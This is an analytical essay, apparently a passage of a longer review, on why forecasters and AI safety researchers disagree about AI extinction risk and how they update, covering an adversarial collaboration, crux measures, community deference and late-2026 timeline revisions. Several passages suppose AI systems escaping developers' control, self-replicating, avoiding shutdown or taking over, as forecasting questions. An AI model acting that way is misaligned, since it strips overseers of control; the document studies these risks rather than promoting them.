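The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. The organisers picked people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the 11 "concerned" participants, they wanted people likely to put the chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

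An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. As in the tournament, this definition excluded a world where many people lived on under permanent AI control.

Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two were asked to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls, and the participants also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and invited them to question experts on it. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no similar list of sceptical reading for the concerned. The project was therefore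 a better test of whether the sceptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned would.

### Why people changed their numbers

Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but not all of them attributed the change to the sceptics' arguments. Three cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Another had found evidence that modern humans were less deadly to other human species than they had assumed. One, partly because of the forum discussions, had come to think that AI might take over without soon killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason. No comparison group followed the same news without the debates, so we can't tell how much the debates contributed.

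Of the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it's hard to say that the group moved in either direction.

One sceptic started with a forecast of 0.000001%. On a call, this person guessed that the forecast had about a 50% chance of changing over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. But someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it already. The sceptic saw the problem and multiplied the forecast by ten, which was a sound change, but later multiplied it by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Forecasters can easily change numbers this small because nothing they do depends on them.

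### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the more distant future, and different views of how the world works in general.

There was little evidence that the disagreement persisted because the two groups had engaged poorly with each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics knew that the concerned saw rapid progress, thought AI systems hard to align with human aims, and expected commercial pressure to make companies careless. The concerned knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories with little evidence behind them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that he saw no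 evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

The match wasn't perfect, however. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Three of the concerned were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as the explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it persuasive.

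### What makes a good crux?

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, the events of the next few years should bring them together. To test this, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, people estimated the probability that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then worked out what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if it did not.

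A question can matter a great deal to both sides and still do nothing to bring them together. Suppose Ruth is at 30% and Paul is at 5%, and both give a 20% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2030:

| | Ruth | Paul | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| If it happens | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| If it doesn't happen | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

Ruth and Paul should expect a gap of 0.2 × 29 + 0.8 × 24 = 25 points, the same as now. This holds for any numbers, as long as they both give the two outcomes the same weights. Each person's possible later credences average out to their present one, so the difference between Ruth and Paul must also average out to the present difference. If one outcome would put Paul above Ruth, the expected size of the gap would be larger than it is now.

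Now suppose they disagree about how likely the escape is. Ruth thinks it has a 50% chance of happening, and her estimate of catastrophe would go to 50% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. Paul thinks it has a 5% chance, and his estimate would go to 43% or 3%. Weighted by these chances, each person's two possible estimates still average to their current one, but the gap between Ruth and Paul will be only 7 points whatever happens. People can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, and it works best if they agree about what it would mean.

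Rosenberg and colleagues measured both properties. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer:

value of information = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

C is the crux, and D is the distance between the probability the person now gives to catastrophe and the one she would give after that answer. The researchers measured distance on a logarithmic scale (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared the result with the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. For Ruth, the answer about the escape is worth about 4% as much as that knowledge in the first example and 17% as much in the second.

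The value of discrimination is how much closer two people expect their beliefs to be once they know the answer to a crux. It is negative if they expect to be further apart. On the logarithmic scale too, two people who give a crux the same probability can't expect its answer to bring them closer.

### The best crux they found

The question that did most to bring the two groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The median concerned participant gave such a conclusion a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

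Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| If METR reports them | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| If it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The gap between the sceptics and the concerned is now 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30 if METR reported these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. With a compromise probability of 22% that METR will report them, the expected gap falls by about one point, or 5.35% on the logarithmic scale.

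Even this may overstate the crux's value. Blake hardly moves either way, so nearly all the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happens. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer.

Other sceptics would respond more than Blake if METR reported the abilities. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but they thought such a report very unlikely. The concerned disagreed among themselves about what it would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught it in time. The wording is also open to dispute. A reader commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one condition could be read as setting a standard that it would take a team of human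 engineers to meet.

We also can't be sure that people would change their minds as they predicted. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked again and recommended spending about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than the median estimate if no disasters happened. The concerned often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy.

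### Were there better cruxes to find?

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their view of the risk of catastrophe if they knew whether the American economy will grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government will require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

The institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, about which events would change their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

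But the popular questions were easy to beat, since the best of them was worth only 0.28% of a crystal ball. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, was worth 6.34%. With only eight raters, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the shortage of good cruxes wasn't just due to a lack of imagination among the 22 participants. Events by 2030 may be weak evidence about what will happen by 2100.

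### Where the 2030 cruxes stand in late 2026

One crux now seems to have an answer. The organisers had asked whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, to one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Under the rules, a panel of experts decides whether AI's part in the proof was large enough.

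The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned 10%. It was a major achievement, but by both groups' own estimates it should hardly change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% with the achievement and 0.10% without it. The concerned group's was 20% with it and 24% without it.

The sceptics would also have halved their estimate if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, but that looks unlikely. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (November 2026), describes a building programme set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. The deadline for the METR question is the end of 2030, so it is too early for anyone to be reassured by a "no". The institute could learn something sooner by asking the participants for new estimates now and comparing them with how they said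 a mathematical breakthrough would change their estimates.

### The same danger at different times

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

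| When a bad outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure comes from a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

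Timing explains a good deal of the disagreement, but I think the groups agree less than their forecasts of 30% and 40% for the year 3000 suggest. The bad outcomes include both extinction and a long, miserable survival, and the groups may have had different outcomes in mind. The median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the sceptics. Many participants also stressed how little anyone can know about the long-run future, and a forecast for the year 3000 must be less reliable than one for 2100.

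The participants also disagreed about how likely very fast economic growth was and what it would mean. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. When the organisers asked all 22 participants how such growth would affect the chance of catastrophe, ten said it would raise it, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that AI was dangerously powerful, and others saw it as proof that people could control AI well enough to profit from it.

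### What has to go right, and what has to go wrong

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups also have different worldviews. The sceptics start from how slowly the world usually changes and how often theories about it fail. The concerned start from the extinctions of large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each side thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim.

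One of the concerned described the difference as a choice of default outcome. The six-step chain to catastrophe had a probability of about 5% when each step had a 60% chance. If survival requires six such steps instead, the probability of catastrophe is about 95%. Two people could agree that the future depends on a long chain of uncertain steps and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires those steps.

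Differences in worldview may well be the deepest source of the disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mostly from the organisers' reading of what people wrote, and it is easy to attribute whatever the other explanations don't cover to worldviews. One commenter pointed out that we don't know whether the concerned trust long theoretical arguments in general or only the one about AI. If they trust only the one about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The organisers could test this by having the same people forecast on other subjects.

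### Waiting for one's own side to move

For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters' median rose to at least 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named researchers said they had halved their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response to those researchers. The concerned participants would respond somewhat to the superforecasters, but much less than to their own experts.

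Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably informational influence. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. People who change sides also tend to lose something by doing so, which makes it more likely that they have a good reason. On this reading, the participants were forecasting evidence they couldn't yet describe.

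But people who expect to follow their group wherever it goes would give the same answers. And even if the respondents only want information, they are seeking it from a narrow set of sources. Someone who trusts only people who already share her view will hear about a mistake only after those people have noticed it. Since the sceptics and the concerned each have their own authorities, new evidence could reach one group years before the other.

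The two readings lead to different predictions. Suppose Ruth has already studied the experiment that made her favourite researcher less worried. If she was using the researcher as a source of information, learning that the researcher is less worried should change her view little. If her view still changes a lot, she is giving weight to the researcher's opinion itself. She may be right to do so if the researcher is better at interpreting experiments, but the more her view changes without her being able to say why, the more it looks like conformity. The organisers could have asked participants how they would react if someone changed their mind and gave reasons, and how they would react if the person gave none.

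### Do scientists do any better?

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of belief on either side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for instance that each theory held under different conditions.

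None of the survey respondents said that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Some of this may be wishful thinking, though people whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to respond. All the respondents had finished or nearly finished a project, and people who gave up may have changed their beliefs less often.

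These scholars could run an experiment together and look at the result, while the people who argued about AI could mostly just exchange arguments and wait. Yet the scholars seldom gave up a theory even with new data in front of them, so the AI participants don't look unusually stubborn. Tetlock worked on both studies, so a comparison by someone with less invested in the method would be useful.

### Does the sceptics' steadiness count against the concerned?

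Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to sway smart people with good forecasting records is very unlikely to be an exception. This reader also thought the concerned had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The superforecasters, in this reader's view, had little to lose by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%, and the reader would have found the case for danger more convincing if they had.

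Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and so needs a longer argument. The critic agreed but did not find this reassuring, because a position that is hard to argue for is also less likely to be true.

The critic has a point, but its strength depends on how easily the sceptics could have been persuaded. Suppose open-minded listeners would stay unpersuaded 30% of the time if catastrophe is coming, because the arguments for it would then tend to be better, and 90% of the time if it isn't. If they stay unpersuaded, Ruth should lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 12.5%. But the organisers chose these sceptics because their estimates had stayed below 1% in a tournament where they had already met many of the arguments. Suppose such people would stay unpersuaded 85% of the time if catastrophe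 is coming and 95% of the time if it isn't. Then Ruth should lower her estimate only to about 28%.

The sceptics' forecasting records matter less here than the critic suggests. They earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and in the tournament the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. The sceptics may also have been reluctant to take the case for danger seriously, because doing so would mean setting aside the caution about dramatic change that had served them well.

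The concerned can't dismiss the result entirely, because their arguments had almost no effect on the sceptics even with better advocates and more time than in the tournament, and a patient audience. But the sceptics' arguments did not bring the concerned anywhere near 1% either, and the organisers had chosen the concerned for being worried. A more revealing experiment would present both cases to several hundred people with good forecasting records and no settled view on AI, and measure which way their views moved.

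## Do people who discuss AI risk all the time follow the evidence or each other?

Most people who change their minds about AI risk talk about it for years in offices, online forums and meetups, without ever joining a tournament or a moderated debate. Nobody records what they believed at the start. The people who talk about it most work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI. Conversation is different among machine-learning researchers, who build the systems, and the social pressure there is often to worry less.

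### Ideas that travel over lunch

Much of what AI safety researchers believe about the overall risk isn't written down. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR AI, describes interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer wanted to record opinions that existed only in people's heads and "in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". Newcomers have to be in those places to hear such opinions, often from people they would like to work for.

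The interviewer asked 17 experts for their own views rather than those of people they trusted, and found more disagreement than expected. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it was too insular or had too little independent thought. But all 17 took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where some of the most worried people work, was available. The interviews therefore missed people who dismiss the risk and some of those most worried about it.

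Ideas also spread in writing. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four channels: online community-building through career advice and forums, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. Some of these channels offer rewards as well as arguments, so someone who hopes for a prize or a job in the field has a practical reason to find its main arguments convincing, even if nobody asks her to.

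In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular in the field answered a survey asking whose judgement they relied on about when advanced AI would arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the question. The organiser suspected that people with their own views were keener to respond, and that some of the others named were themselves deferring to people on the list, which would mean the list represented fewer separate opinions than names.

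### What safety leaders believe

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the average was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

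The attendees disagree a great deal for people who go to the same events. To move from 14% to 50%, a person needs evidence about six times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A gap that large suggests the attendees didn't mainly copy one another's numbers.

Some of the spread in answers comes from the question's wording. One person put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and another didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The question also didn't specify AI as the cause.

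The attendees differed widely about how large the danger is, but it is more telling that none of them gave less than 5%. That was the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

They agreed more about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members that recommended this priority, and then presented the answers as a consensus. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. They accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic did. If they recorded when each person answered, they could compare answers from before and after the memos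 went out.

### Four ways to end up agreeing

A group can become more worried even if none of its members changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people have thought about AI catastrophe. 900 sceptics put its probability at 5% and 100 worried people put it at 40%, so the average is 8.5%. If 2% of the sceptics and 30% of the worried people join a discussion group, it will have 18 sceptics and 30 worried members, with an average of 27%. If half the sceptics then leave because they are tired of being outnumbered, and three of the worried members also leave, the average rises to 31%.

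The same process works in reverse at a company where worried people don't apply or soon resign. Paul's colleagues may treat extinction as science fiction because the people who disagreed work somewhere else.

Agreement can also come from deference to a few respected people, or from evidence that everyone has seen. These causes usually occur together, but each should leave a different trace:

| Why members agree | What researchers could look for |
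|---|---|
| Worried people join | Newcomers gave high estimates before their first meeting |
| Sceptics leave | Those who left gave lower estimates than those who stayed |
| Members defer to a few people | Estimates follow a respected person's number, even when she gives no new reasons |
| Members saw the same evidence | Outsiders who see it without meeting the group move about as far |

Hardly anyone has tracked individuals' estimates over time. The survey of safety leaders recorded each person's estimate once, so it can't show whether they were already at 25% when they entered the field. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Anyone who still has the list could send them the same questions again and compare those who have left the field with those who stayed. That would be one of the easiest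 ways to learn something new on this question.

Ruth's group is still recruiting, so it could measure how much of its worry came from attracting people who were already worried and how much from people changing their minds. It would need to ask all newcomers for a private estimate of the risk when they first came, then write to them for another one a year later, whether or not they had stayed.

### Warnings about deference

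Outside critics think the field's habits make its agreement less impressive. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues' account and says this culture is behind much of today's AI research and policymaking. The philosopher David Thorstad, a long-standing critic of high estimates of existential risk, has complained that much of the case for them appears in blog posts and forum comments rather than in peer-reviewed journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is milder, suggesting that worried researchers who built their own intellectual world left behind academia's problems, but perhaps also some of its strengths.

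The field's defenders can reply that forums are fast and open to strangers, and that bad arguments often get a public rebuttal within hours. They can also point out that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were famous scientists long before they began to warn about AI, and didn't need the approval of anyone in AI safety. The two scientists' warnings fairly answer the charge that only insiders believe in the danger. They are weaker evidence that people reach this belief independently, because both scientists had years to hear the same arguments as everyone else.

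How a belief spreads is only indirect evidence about whether it's true. Sceptical beliefs spread through friends, jobs and respected people too. The critics' point affects how much weight to give the number of people who agree, and Ruth can accept it without lowering her opinion of any particular argument.

Insiders give similar warnings. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who give a forecast also say where it came from. One of its model answers is "I honestly don't know who to defer to". To avoid "deference cascades", a forecaster gives probabilities in *Broad timelines* that are closer to a personal view than to one that fully accounts for other people's views. The forecaster concedes in a footnote that the two are hard to separate, because the personal view came from talking to many people.

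A person who wants the best estimate for a decision should take other people's views into account, but her estimate is more useful to others if she leaves those views out. She could publish both numbers instead of choosing one.

In a comment on a copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader described their own forecasts by saying which of two well-known forecasters they were closer to. The reader was using other people's numbers as a reference point, much as participants in Sherif's dark room used their partners' estimates. But this reader also looked at the numbers again, publicly withdrew part of the comparison, and admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

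People in the field also argue openly about its most famous figures. According to Longterm Wiki, a forum post on how far to defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk drew 194 comments. A community that debates Yudkowsky's authority at such length isn't enforcing agreement very strictly, though forum arguments can't show how it treats someone who says the whole danger is imaginary.

### When worry is the embarrassing view

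Machine-learning researchers who bring up extinction often risk looking foolish to their colleagues. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was 75 and had won the highest award in computer science, so he had more freedom to speak than a doctoral student who needs a reference from a sceptical supervisor.

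*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, about AI safety. Some of their written comments show how a norm can work. After reading a passage that extended current trends in AI, one respondent wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The respondent has a reasonable point about extrapolation. But if a senior researcher said this in a meeting, a colleague who found the trend worrying would also learn that she might lose some respect by saying so.

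Field asked experts how familiar they were with basic AI safety ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% knew at most the name. Even for "the AI alignment problem," a third knew at most the name.

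People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

Learning the arguments may partly explain why some people worry more about AI, but the evidence is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity predicts about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the link may come from the roughly 9% of respondents who were AI safety researchers, who both knew the terms and worried more. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms.

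People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents weren't familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The safety researchers also had gaps, and knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts didn't differ significantly in their effects. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the texts that explained the danger should have raised concern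 more than the one that didn't. But only 87 people took part, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading can't show what months of conversation would do.

The experts' answers were also less sceptical than the stereotype. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the figures for the whole profession could be quite different.

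Field could have learned more about the norm by asking people to guess how their colleagues would answer. If 77% privately think researchers should be concerned but most of them expect only 30% of their colleagues to agree, many will keep quiet, and their silence will make the low estimate seem right. The same question would be just as useful in AI safety offices, where people may be hiding doubts.

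### A disagreement that a mathematics contest could test

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, argued for weeks in writing about how AI would develop, and other researchers joined in. Yudkowsky expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful quite suddenly, while Christiano expected it to improve more continuously and transform the economy first. They had known each other's views for years, and neither persuaded the other of much.

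Yudkowsky and Christiano also found it surprisingly hard to name an event they disagreed about, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

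The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. If the contest was a fair test of Yudkowsky's general view, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give that view about a two-in-three chance of being right. That is a modest gain after so much argument. Both men had thought the outcome unlikely, as had the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest up to 2025, and the two systems did fail on the hardest problem that year, the sixth.

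Christiano had written in early 2022 how he would respond to a gold medal. Among other things, he might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, close to the ratio of 2 between the two forecasts, so the planned change was reasonable. Anyone can later compare such a statement with what the person does, which makes it harder to adopt friends' views and present the change as a response to evidence.

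Christiano has become much more alarmed since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause in development. On timing, this brings him closer to what Yudkowsky had warned about. But AI progressed for five years between the discussions and his new forecast, so it would be wrong to credit the discussions with the change.

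### Six forecasters and one report

Christiano's forecast was one of several that shifted that month. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

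Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest forecast, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

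Six people who work together changed their minds in the same direction in the same week. They could have learned something or influenced each other, and we can't tell which from the change alone.

Several facts suggest that the authors followed the evidence rather than each other. They name METR's report as their biggest single source and explain why it surprised them. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They then forecast the arrival date in several ways. For example, extending the recent trend gives mid to late 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. Readers can judge each of these steps, and reject any of them, without knowing who the authors talk to.

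The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's lengthened by about a year during 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shortened the forecasts again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed them. People who only reinforced one another's fears would be unlikely to produce this record. Few other groups that discuss AI risk publish their forecasts so often or grade their own predictions.

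But when a measurement is surprising, that is also a reason to doubt it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an acceleration this large, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% if it weren't. After the report, she should raise her estimate to only 25%. If she had trusted her model less and started at 20%, she should raise it to 67%. So how much the authors should have changed their forecast depends on how much they trusted their model before the report. They admit they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

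Outsiders also can't fully check the report's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who adopt the conclusion are therefore partly deferring to METR. That seems reasonable, since METR had access they lacked and took no payment from Anthropic. But a hundred people who became more worried that week may have been relying on the judgement of a few.

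The commentators didn't work separately either. Cotra published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) the day after METR's report, and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland in it for comments. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project. A reader who saw METR's report, Cotra's article and the AI Futures update might think that three sources had confirmed one another, when the last two were largely interpretations of the first.

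### Too fast, or too late?

Not everyone else who follows the subject closely agreed. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them were making up for earlier failures to update. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. If they had expected roughly what METR found, they should have changed their forecasts months before. The AI Futures forecasters can answer that their model hadn't predicted it, but people who shifted without having written down what they expected can't show that they were surprised.

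The economist Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an article and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which can't show whether automated research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expected a bottleneck between the two have no reason to drop that view. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain a large part of the acceleration.

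Researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work may be influenced by what their colleagues say. Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up in informal Slack polls, answering with emoji reactions that colleagues can normally see, and the reported figure reached twelvefold in October. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep the latest AI. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The gap may partly reflect a real difference between the companies, but the questions were also very different, and people who can see colleagues reporting a tenfold speed-up may hesitate to report a slight one. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. AI Futures' forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on them, because the method that relies on them most directly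 gives the latest of its dates.

Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters shorten their timelines a lot after alarming news, they should lengthen them after reassuring news of similar strength. Soon afterwards, on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published mixed results from METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses fit the bottleneck Tadepalli described. The next AI Futures update should show how much weight its forecasters give them.

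An earlier date for powerful AI also doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of catastrophe. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February, those who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Someone who adopts the new dates still has to decide how much they change the risk, and METR's report contains little about that.

The dates will be easier to judge than almost any other forecast about AI risk, because 2027 is close. But the AI Futures authors assumed in their forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, and they are urging companies and governments to slow it down. If there is a slowdown and no superhuman researcher arrives, Tadepalli and the AI Futures authors could each reasonably claim to have been right.

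## Does a conversation with a chatbot separate argument from social pressure?

Ruth's friends give her arguments, but she also has a reason to want to agree with them. A chatbot can give her the arguments with nobody else in the room, and she doesn't need its approval, so if she changes her mind, conformity is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also rewrite a chatbot's instructions to remove one part of the conversation at a time, which is hard to do with people. The separation isn't perfect, because participants know that researchers will see their answers.

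### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

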